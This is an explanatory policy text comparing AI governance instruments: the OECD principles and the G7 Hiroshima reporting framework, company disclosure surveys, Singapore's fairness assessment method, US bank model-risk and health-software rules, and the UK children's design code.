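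Business groups in the United States object that sectoral bargaining imposes terms on companies that never negotiated them and on workers who never voted for a union. A rule that suits a hospital chain with its own software staff could be unworkable for a clinic with five employees. Some union organisers worry that workers will see less reason to join if they get the terms anyway. Enforcement could suffer, since a grievance usually starts with a shop steward and a workplace without members doesn't have one.

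Some North American employers already bargain jointly with unions over AI. The Hollywood unions negotiate with an alliance that represents the major studios, so their 2023 terms applied across most of the industry. Ontario's hospitals also bargain together, so one board's refusal in August denied the staff of 57 hospitals the AI clause they had asked for.

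## The OECD principles and voluntary reporting

Unlike a union contract, the OECD principles don't bind the companies that build and use AI, and the OECD can't inspect or fine anyone. It can write texts for legislators to copy, compare governments' policies, and invite companies to describe their own practices. The one part of its work that legislators have copied almost word for word is its definition of an AI system, which doesn't protect anyone by itself.

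### How the definition became law

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The US Congress used nearly the same wording in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The European Commission also borrowed from the OECD definition when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but added a list of techniques that counted as AI, including machine learning and statistical methods. Critics said the list would cover much ordinary software and soon be out of date.

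EU legislators dropped the list during the negotiations and moved towards the OECD's approach, which describes what a system does rather than how programmers built it. The OECD was revising its text at the same time. Chatbots produce content, which the 2019 definition didn't mention, and they learn many of their aims from data rather than from explicit human instructions. The OECD adopted its new definition in November 2023, a month before the EU reached political agreement on the Act.

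| | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | The same |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | The same |
| What it does | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
| Outputs | Such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The same |
| Autonomy | Varies between systems | Designed to operate with varying levels |
| Adapting after release | Varies between systems | May adapt |

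The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, uses the OECD's definition too.

In the EU the definition has legal consequences, because the AI Act's duties don't apply to systems outside it. The definition requires that a system "infers", and the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act has the same gap as the US memoranda. In February 2025 the Commission had to issue guidelines to explain the definition.

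Legislators had good reasons to copy the definition but not the values. Any AI law needs a definition, and a company that sells in thirty countries would rather check its product against one definition than thirty. A definition also imposes nothing on a company until a legislature attaches a duty to it, so countries that want to subsidise AI and countries that want to restrict it can use the same one.

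People also fight over definitions, as the lobbying over New York's hiring law showed, but agreeing on the text settles most of the dispute. Legislators who agree on the word "fairness" still have to decide who must ensure it, how to measure it and what threshold to set.

The AI Act imposes duties on some subjects that the OECD's values cover, such as transparency, human oversight and robustness. The OECD's influence on those duties is hard to establish. The Act's preamble refers to a different text, the 2019 ethics guidelines by an expert group the Commission appointed.

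### What the OECD's reviews count

The OECD's Recommendation also makes five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build up the data and computing power that AI needs, set suitable policy, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The OECD's first review of implementation, in 2021, focused on these. The second, in 2023, covered what countries had reported to the OECD's policy database by that May. It described national strategies and the bodies that oversee them, expert groups, ethics frameworks, AI-specific regulation, and schemes that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also gave policy examples for each of the ten principles and recommendations.

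Such a review can show that a policy exists. Suppose a country adopts an AI strategy, appoints an ethics council and publishes a guideline on fairness, while its benefits agency keeps using a fraud tool that wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest claimants. The country can report three new initiatives even though claimants are no better off. To find out whether the guideline had any effect, the government would have to measure the tool's errors before and after publishing it, which it doesn't have to do when it reports its policies.

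The OECD (2026) introduced the newer instrument, the OECD.AI Index, in a technical paper in February. It combines 28 indicators and covers OECD member countries. Its five components match the five recommendations to governments rather than the five values. A country can presumably raise its score by funding more research, regardless of how its agencies' software affects people.

The OECD acknowledges these limits. It doesn't present the index as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and it advises care in comparing one year with the next because the indicators and data may change. The index helps officials see where their country's AI policy is thin, which is a reasonable aim. In June 2026 the OECD added a policy toolkit to help governments put the principles into practice. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* commented that doing so remains a challenge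 for many of them, seven years after the OECD adopted the principles.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The OECD's most detailed work with companies began with the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large rich democracies. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders started a process on advanced AI, prompted by the rapid spread of chatbots and image generators. By December they had endorsed two main texts. The guiding principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct gives developers more detailed guidance and asks them to take eleven actions:

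1. identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish a system's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses;
4. share information and report incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. invest in security;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. prioritise research that reduces risks;
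9. prioritise AI that addresses major problems, such as climate change and disease;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is voluntary. It sets no tests or thresholds, and it gives people whom a system affects no right to notice or review. But the G7 did want to know whether companies followed it, which is more than the sponsors of most charters have tried to find out. In March 2024 its ministers committed to developing a way to monitor the code, with the OECD's help. That summer 20 organisations from 10 countries took part in a pilot, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. It consisted of 39 questions in seven sections, most of them open:

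- risk identification and evaluation;
- risk management and information security;
- transparency about advanced systems;
- governance and incident management;
- ways to authenticate content and trace its origin;
- research on safety and risks to society;
- human and global interests.

### The first reports

The fullest study of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Hiroshima AI Process), by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). It comes from two American policy institutes, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution. The study draws on all 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people in the field and interviews with some of those involved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon, but the study is fairly critical of how large companies answered.

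Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Their reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

The organisations reported on different things. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Eight wrote mostly as developers of AI, six wrote mostly as deployers, and the rest took a hybrid or other approach. Some marked whole groups of questions as not applicable. If one company describes its ethics committee and another describes the tests it ran on its latest chatbot, a customer who reads both reports can't tell whether the first company tests its products or whether the second has a committee.

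The form caused part of the problem because many questions asked whether an organisation did something rather than how, so companies could reply that they had a privacy policy and say little about its contents. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside pages, which companies can later change or delete. Bogen and colleagues found that the developers of the largest models, which had the staff to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to documents they had already published.

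Few answers could be checked. Most organisations didn't distinguish existing measures from planned ones. They described red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores.

The OECD does not check the substance of the reports either. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but this depends on someone else discovering the breach. The OECD also states that being listed does not certify compliance with the code.

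### What participants gained

In *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports on the OECD's website, several participants said that writing the report had clarified roles and improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives. They could also compare themselves with their peers, and some used the report to show clients or governments that they took the subject seriously. These benefits are plausible, since few companies otherwise ask all three departments to answer the same questions. But the benefits go to the company, and they don't depend on anyone outside reading the report.

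Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because it would penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. The objection is reasonable, since a company that admits its tests often fail would rank below one that stays silent. But Bogen and colleagues observe that without comparison, a company with good practices gains little reputation from reporting them. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design the framework filed a report.

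In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues proposed changes. The most important for enforcement were that the framework should:

- specify which questions apply to developers, deployers and advisers, and to companies of different sizes;
- mix tick-box questions with open ones, and ask for some numbers;
- have companies separate measures in use from measures they plan;
- state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it, when, and what they found.

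They also suggested that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. This would give companies a financial incentive to report and would not need a new law, but governments would need some assurance that the reports were true.

### The 2026 round

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 and adopted several of these ideas. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and includes questions about AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI to a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic had committed to the first round, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025), but neither was on the 2026 list of pledges, though either could still file.

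By the end of September the OECD had received 31 reports, compared with 25 in all of 2025 by its own count. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, explain that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The OECD will include reports received by 15 January 2027 in a fuller analysis.

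In the new form's first results on agents, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, according to *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026). Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks that agents create. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, where much of the danger lies. Nobody could have calculated these shares reliably from the 2025 reports. But they still measure what organisations say about themselves, so an organisation that ticks the box and does nothing raises the total as much as one that has spent a year on the problem.

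Voluntary reporting also overlaps with binding law. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French safety organisation, compared the new questions with the EU AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the questions concern requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58 per cent of these align strongly or partially, so a little under half of all the questions match the EU rules at least in part. A company can therefore reuse evidence it has prepared for EU regulators in its Hiroshima report. However, the OECD warns that taking part doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework.

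### What 2,972 companies disclose

Organisations file Hiroshima reports voluntarily, so those that do probably take AI governance more seriously than most. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers a wider range of companies. The two organisations based their survey of how companies govern AI on UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries have endorsed, and looked for the answers in what companies had already published.

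The sample was mostly large companies, with more from the sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages, and recorded an answer only if the text stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The results cover 2,972 companies in eleven sectors.

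| What the company discloses | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any impact assessment of its AI | 28% |
| A way to trace a system's ethical impact to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

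The share of companies reporting a practice falls as the questions move from intentions to the records an inspector would want. A company without a register of its models may not know which of its systems a new law covers. Of the 836 companies that disclosed some kind of impact assessment, about 240 (28.7 per cent) also disclosed a policy on human oversight. Fewer than one company in ten reported assessing effects on human rights.

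These figures measure disclosure, and they probably understate what companies do. A bank may test its credit software thoroughly and publish nothing about it, and the researchers recorded unclear statements as insufficient information. Similarly, a missing audit in New York could mean several things. But a company that publishes a human oversight policy may not follow it. The sample is also mostly large companies, and the smaller ones in it disclosed less.

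Few of the nearly 3,000 companies studied cited the OECD principles. About 386 named a framework, and of these 53 per cent named the EU AI Act, 12 per cent NIST's framework and 10 per cent the ISO/IEC standards. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima process were also on the researchers' list but ranked lower, so at most about 40 companies can have cited each.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework when it is backed by law. Nearly half of the companies that cited the EU AI Act operate outside the EU, which is consistent with that conclusion because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell into the EU. But the Act was also by far the most publicised text on the list, and most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Some of these companies may have cited it because their lawyers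 expected to need it.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD has one procedure that an outsider can start, under its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines, which date from 1976, set out what adhering governments expect of companies, including respect for human rights and labour standards. Companies should practise due diligence, which the OECD breaks into six steps: adopt policies, identify harm, stop or prevent it, track the results, report on them, and help remedy harm the company has caused. A 2023 revision extended these expectations to the development, sale and use of technology, and the OECD has written due diligence guidance specifically for AI.

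Each adhering government must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints about companies. A complaint generally goes through these stages:

1. A union, a campaign group or an affected person files it.
2. The contact point decides whether the issue merits further examination.
3. If so, it offers mediation, which the company may refuse.
4. It publishes a statement with the outcome and often makes recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company breached the Guidelines.

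A contact point can't impose a fine or order compensation, but a government can add its own consequences. Canada, for example, may stop helping a company win business abroad if the company refuses to take part.

The complaints closest to AI have concerned surveillance. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, alleging that its spyware had been used against Bahraini activists. The contact point couldn't confirm this, but it found that the company's human rights policy and due diligence fell short of the Guidelines. In 2021 the Swiss contact point accepted part of a complaint about the bank UBS and its links to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Campaigners accused Hikvision of helping the authorities monitor Uyghurs, and the contact point had to consider how far a bank is responsible for companies in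 its funds.

Neither case examined how software had scored or ranked anyone. A claimant who lost her housing benefit over a fraud score could try this route against a multinational vendor by arguing that it had never checked for wrongful flags. She wouldn't have to prove that the vendor broke a law, which makes the procedure broader than most court claims. But if the vendor refused to mediate, the most she could expect from the contact point would be a critical statement on a government website.

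## Sector codes in finance, health and children's online services

If charter clauses stall because nobody has the authority to impose them, they should do better in sectors where a regulator has that authority. A bank supervisor can send examiners to read a bank's files and, in the worst case, take away its licence. Regulators of health software and personal data also have real powers in their fields. By contrast, a contact point that hears a complaint under the OECD Guidelines can only criticise the company.

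### Singapore's principles for banks and insurers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers and securities firms. In 2018 it published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI and data analytics. The committee behind them included DBS, OCBC Bank, Allianz and the Singapore stock exchange, according to Finextra's *Singapore's MAS preps guidelines for ethical use of AI and data analytics*. OpenGov Asia reported that MAS didn't intend the principles to be prescriptive.

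Four of them concern fairness:

- Decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it.
- The firm should be able to justify using personal attributes, such as nationality, as inputs.
- The firm should regularly review its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
- The firm should regularly review decisions to check that its models behave as intended.

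It is clear who holds the duty, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) knows which firms it supervises. But the principles don't define systematic disadvantage or specify how to measure it.

MAS therefore set up the Veritas consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms to work out an assessment method, which it published in January 2021. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, describes the method from the inside, since his employer, the non-profit Gradient Institute, helped to write it. The people responsible for a system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor judges from the answers how far the system meets the fairness principles. The questions fall into five parts, which Jamieson and Lai (2021), in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, list:

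1. Describe the system's objectives and context.
2. Examine the data and models for unintended bias.
3. Measure disadvantage.
4. Justify the use of personal attributes.
5. Examine how the firm monitors and reviews the system.

The consortium left the choice of fairness measure to each system's owners. McCalman argues that every measure implies an ethical position, and that no general method could pick the right one for every system. The owners "stake a claim" by declaring what they think fairness requires and how they will measure it, preferably while still designing the system. The assessor then checks whether the system meets the declared goal.

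This separates the question of whether a goal is fair from the question of whether a system achieves it, which people often confuse. An expert can use evidence to answer whether the system achieves its goal. McCalman hoped that customers, ethics panels and regulators would challenge the goal itself, but they can do so only if the bank shares its assessment. He acknowledged that an assessment contains information banks regard as highly sensitive.

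### A life insurance assessment, step by step

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with the consultancy Accenture on a refined version of the method and tried it on life insurance. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to offer existing customers "simplified underwriting", a faster route to a policy. The assessment went roughly like this:

1. **Find the harm.** The model may fail to offer the faster route to a customer who qualifies for it.
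2. **Set the objective.** Among customers who qualify, the rate of such errors should not differ by more than 20 per cent between groups.
3. **Choose the measure.** The insurer divides one group's false negative rate, or miss rate, by another's.
4. **Choose the groups.** It compares customers by gender and by ethnicity.
5. **Measure.** The ethnic groups pass. Gender fails, because the model misses men more often than women with a similar actuarial risk.
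6. **Correct.** After weighing fairness against performance, the insurer gives men and women different cut-off scores, which brings the ratio within the limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model misses 300 of 1,000 qualifying men and 200 of 1,000 qualifying women. The men's miss rate is 50 per cent higher, so the model fails. To correct this, the insurer relaxes the cut-off for men until the model misses only 230 of them, which narrows the gap to 15 per cent. The model will then probably approve more men who don't qualify, and the insurer will pay their extra claims.

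Even a 20 per cent limit is ambiguous unless the formula specifies which rate is the baseline. If the model missed 245 men, the men's rate would be 22.5 per cent above the women's, which exceeds the limit, but the women's rate would be 18 per cent below the men's, which is within it. An insurer that hadn't written down its formula in advance could choose the comparison that passes.

The hypothetical insurer's 20 per cent limit comes from the four-fifths rule for hiring, and the insurer adopted it through its own internal governance. Nothing about insurance errors makes that the right figure. The insurer's remedy of separate cut-offs for men and women would also be hard to defend in American hiring, where such cut-offs count as intentional discrimination.

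Singapore's second fairness principle allows firms to use personal attributes such as nationality if they can justify doing so. HSBC relied on this principle in a simulated study of loan marketing. Foreign nationals had historically had fewer loans approved, and the study found that ignoring nationality would lead to more rejections for them, so HSBC kept nationality in the model.

Both published cases are simulations. Banks in the consortium assessed similar real systems but did not publish the results. Swiss Re had four comparable models in use in South East Asia but published an assessment of an imaginary one. The examples show that a firm can carry out the method, but not how often real systems fail it or what firms do when one does.

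### From method to supervisory expectation

In 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 members, released five white papers and an open-source toolkit, according to Mondo Visione (2022). That June, MAS published a review of how some institutions were applying the principles. The method remained voluntary, and Jamieson and Lai stressed that it created no regulatory obligations.

MAS moved closer to a requirement in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk management to complement the 2018 principles. The industry association ASIFMA (2026) objected that the scope was too broad. MAS issued the final text on 7 October 2026, and it still covers every financial institution and every form of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that boards and senior managers must provide effective oversight with clear accountabilities,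 and that firms are responsible for risks from AI they buy from others.

Firms can introduce the guidelines in stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and the controls over a system's life cycle a year later. The draft guidelines listed fairness among the life-cycle controls, Fintech News Singapore reported. If MAS kept that arrangement, its supervisors will start to expect fairness controls nearly ten years after it published the fairness principles.

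A firm that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no penalty for that alone, but MAS takes the firm's conduct into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. Banks depend on their supervisor's good opinion, so this gives them a stronger incentive to comply than the OECD can offer. Under the 2018 principles, firms should give customers a way to appeal against automated decisions, but the principles don't give a customer who is refused a loan the right to sue a firm that offers no appeal.

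Like MAS, the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR (2026) avoids setting a number. In a July 2026 discussion paper, it gives firms reference points for choosing fairness metrics and thresholds, but insists that these choices cannot be fully standardised. So even an expert regulator may leave the threshold to the firms it supervises.

### US guidance on model risk

American bank supervisors had been examining models since long before the AI charters. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or somebody misuses it. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people other than the developers test them. These reviewers needed enough expertise and standing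 to force changes, which the guidance called "effective challenge". Validation had three parts:

- checking that the model's design and assumptions are sound;
- monitoring whether it still works as conditions change;
- comparing its predictions with what happened.

SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk at banks, called for independent testing much as a charter might. But a bank following it was mainly protecting itself, as it would be under ISO's definition of risk, so a reviewer could reasonably give wrongful loan rejections a low priority.

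On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

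Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. KPMG (2026) explains that they will criticise only insufficient risk management that is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of law. The revision also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds banks are adopting fastest. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* warns auditors not to treat this as an exemption, because other duties still apply to those tools.

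The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the agency's own term for the technology. It covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. Its sixteen components cover permitted uses, human control, testing, documentation and internal audit, among other matters. The risk tiers and controls are labelled "illustrative", so a bank that sorted its systems differently would not necessarily be doing anything wrong.

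The strongest protection for American borrowers comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law that doesn't mention AI. A lender must generally notify a rejected applicant within 30 days and either give her the specific reasons or tell her how to get them. She can sue if it doesn't. The rules under the Act already reject "internal standards or policies" as too vague a reason, and Colorado's draft rules on AI decisions use the same phrase. The Act works for AI because Congress made the duty apply to refusals regardless of the technology used.

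### Health-record software

Doctors rarely choose the predictive tools they see on screen, which often come with the hospital's electronic record system. Epic, a large American vendor, supplied one that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays there. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the tool missed 1,709 of those cases (67 per cent). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (12 per cent) involved sepsis. Epic had reported considerably better performance, but a doctor looking at the alert had no easy way to find out how the tool had been tested.

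The US health department's technology office certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals that use uncertified software can lose Medicare money, so more than nine in ten hospitals use certified products. In January 2024 the office published a rule on predictive tools supplied with certified software. From 1 January 2025, vendors had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each tool, in nine groups.

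| Group of fields | What a doctor could learn about a sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed and paid for it, and what the score means |
| Purpose | Which patients and staff it is for, and whether it informs or replaces a decision |
| Cautions | Settings and patients for which it is unsuitable |
| Development | Whose records trained it, and whether it uses race or sex as an input |
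| Fairness process | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested it on data from elsewhere, and how |
| Performance | Measured accuracy and fairness |
| Maintenance | How often anyone checks it after release |
| Updates | How often the developer revises it and corrects problems |

The Blueprint asked for notice and explanation in general terms, whereas here an inspector could open the software and count the fields. The vendor also had to analyse and reduce the risks of its predictive tools and publish a summary of how it did so. Tools that follow published clinical evidence rather than patterns in data had a shorter list of 13 fields, so a vendor that switched techniques would still have to disclose some information. Under OMB's memoranda, a federal agency that switches techniques can avoid disclosure altogether.

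The office set no minimum performance standard, so a tool that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases could comply if the vendor disclosed its performance. For several fields, including external validation, a vendor could state that the information wasn't available. That would at least have warned the Michigan doctors that nobody outside had tested the tool. The duty applied only to vendors, and only for tools they supplied themselves. Patients had no right to see the fields.

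In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the disclosure requirement as part of a deregulatory package that would drop more than half of the programme's certification criteria. The office took comments until 27 February 2026, and whether the fields remain depends on the final rule. A hospital that relies on them should check the criteria in force.

### A voluntary code for health AI

The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit of hospitals, technology companies and others, has published its own template for describing a tool, the "applied model card". Developers use it to report intended use, training data, known risks and performance, much as they did under the federal rule, and the coalition designed it partly to help vendors comply with that rule. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on using AI responsibly.

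A hospital can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't fill in the card, and a large hospital system, unlike a small clinic, has enough purchasing power to make that refusal matter. If the vendor fills in the card badly or leaves it blank, the coalition has no licence to revoke. Accreditation could change this, since American hospitals often rely on it to qualify for Medicare, but the 2025 guidance is voluntary.

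The coalition also drew criticism for its membership. It had planned a network of "assurance labs" to test health AI, and some Republicans in Congress feared that large organisations would end up vetting products that competed with their own. A voluntary code can draw on the knowledge of the people who build and use the tools, but those same people then decide what counts as good practice.

### From a UN convention to children's apps

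The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires the child's best interests to be a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. The UK ratified the treaty in 1991, but a treaty alone doesn't give a British child any right they can enforce against a games company.

Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords who founded the campaign group 5Rights, led the effort to change this for online services. Parliament added a clause to the Data Protection Act 2018 requiring the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, to write a code on "age-appropriate design". The Commissioner had to take account of the UK's obligations under the Convention and the different needs of children at different ages. The Age Appropriate Design Code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt.

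The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code applies to apps, games, social media and other online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services are meant for adults. Its first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, in words close to those of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The other fourteen standards are more practical. For example, services should switch off options that use location or profiling by default, unless they can show a compelling reason not to, taking the child's best interests into account. Options that make a child's location visible to others should switch off again after each session.

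Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but courts and the Commissioner must take it into account where it is relevant, and a company that ignores it will find it hard to show that it complies with data protection law. Breaking that law can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The code didn't need its own inspectors or penalties because Parliament attached it to a law that already had both.

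### What an inspector can see in the product

An inspector can test part of the code by signing up as a 13-year-old and recording every setting. Other standards in the code concern what happens on the company's servers or in its meetings, which this test can't show.

| How to check | Standards |
|---|---|
| Mostly by using the product | Transparency; default settings; geolocation; parental controls; nudge techniques; online tools for exercising rights |
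| Partly by using it, partly from records | Age-appropriate application; policies and community standards; profiling; connected toys and devices |
| Mostly from records and staff | Best interests of the child; data protection impact assessments; detrimental use of data; data minimisation; data sharing |

Profiling belongs in the middle row because a switch set to "off" doesn't prove that the servers have stopped building a profile. An inspector could open two accounts with identical settings, watch dieting videos on one and football on the other, and compare what the service recommends a week later. If the feeds differ, the service is still using the child's behaviour. The company may reply that recommendations are its core service, and the code doesn't require a switch for profiling essential to the core service a child has asked for. Whether a video feed qualifies is a matter of judgement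 that test accounts can't settle.

The best interests standard is even harder to check. A company can document that it considered children's sleep, for example, and still send them notifications at eleven at night. An inspector could see the notification on the phone, but would need the company's assessment to learn whether the company had weighed a child's sleep against anything else.

### Platform changes and fines

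Several large platforms changed their products shortly before the adaptation year ended. In the summer of 2021, Instagram began making younger teenagers' new accounts private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, later counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, more than in any other year.

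The timing suggests that the code mattered but doesn't prove it. The companies also faced pressure from the US Congress and European regulators that year, and they seldom attributed their changes to a particular law. Wood had helped run the office that wrote the code. He also counted announcements, so a minor new menu and a private default for millions of teenagers could count equally. Still, most of the well-known changes are to default settings, the kind of standard that anyone with a phone can check.

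The Commissioner's office was slow to impose fines. In April 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for using the data of children under 13 without parental consent, but the conduct predated the code. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over the risk assessment for its chatbot, and it closed the case in May 2024 after Snap revised the assessment. In 2024 the office went through the sign-up process at 34 social media and video platforms and questioned 11 of them about default settings, location or age checks. New York's consumer department could have inspected employers' websites in the same way.

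In March 2025 the office opened investigations into TikTok, Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur. In February 2026 it fined Imgur's owner about £250,000 and Reddit more than £14 million, largely because they hadn't properly checked users' ages or assessed the risks to children. The first large data protection fine for conduct while the code was in force came more than four years after companies were supposed to comply.

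### The five questions in each sector

| | Singapore's AI guidelines | US model-risk guidance | US health software rule of 2024 | UK children's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Financial institutions | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion | Vendors of certified software | Online services that children are likely to use |
| Which systems | All AI | Models, without generative or agentic AI | Predictive tools the vendor supplies | Services that process personal data |
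| What test | Each firm chooses | Each bank chooses | Whether the fields are there | Fixed defaults for some standards, judgement for others |
| Who checks | MAS | Bank examiners | Certification bodies | Information Commissioner |
| What follows a failure | A worse risk assessment | Criticism if linked to unsafe practice or a breach of law | Correction or loss of certification | Corrective order or fine under data protection law |

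When a sector already has a regulator, it is reliably clear who must comply and who inspects, two questions that New York and the drafters of the EU AI Act struggled to settle. It is less reliably clear what the inspector should test. Only the health rule and parts of the children's code give inspectors something to check that the company hasn't chosen itself, and in both cases it is a data field or an on/off setting. Sector-wide union agreements, such as those in Hollywood, also have to rely on tests that people can check without examining the software.

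Critics of sector codes argue that the industry shapes them. Banks and insurers sat on the FEAT committee, made up much of the Veritas consortium, and helped write another AI risk toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. Their involvement probably explains why each firm may choose its own fairness measure, though McCalman gives a serious philosophical reason for allowing this. The industry didn't get everything it wanted, since MAS kept the broad scope that ASIFMA had opposed. The children's code instead came from a campaign and an Act of Parliament, and it contains more fixed defaults than any of the financial texts.

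It is harder to tell whether enforcement is weak in finance than in children's services, because the Commissioner's fines are public but supervisors usually keep their discussions with banks confidential. Outsiders can't know whether MAS has pressed a bank to withdraw an unfair credit model or has never asked about one. Even if MAS did get a model corrected, a rejected borrower would gain little if she never heard about it.

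Sector regulators can also change their priorities without any change in the law. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in lending. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that both agencies adopted standards in August 2026 that direct examiners to material financial risks. Wrongful loan rejections are unlikely to count as such risks. The health department proposed to drop its disclosure fields less than a year after vendors had to provide them.

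The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the children's protections somewhat harder to undo. It amended data protection law so that services likely to be used by children must consider how best to protect and support those children when designing their data processing. A future Commissioner could rewrite the code's fifteen standards, but only Parliament could remove that duty.
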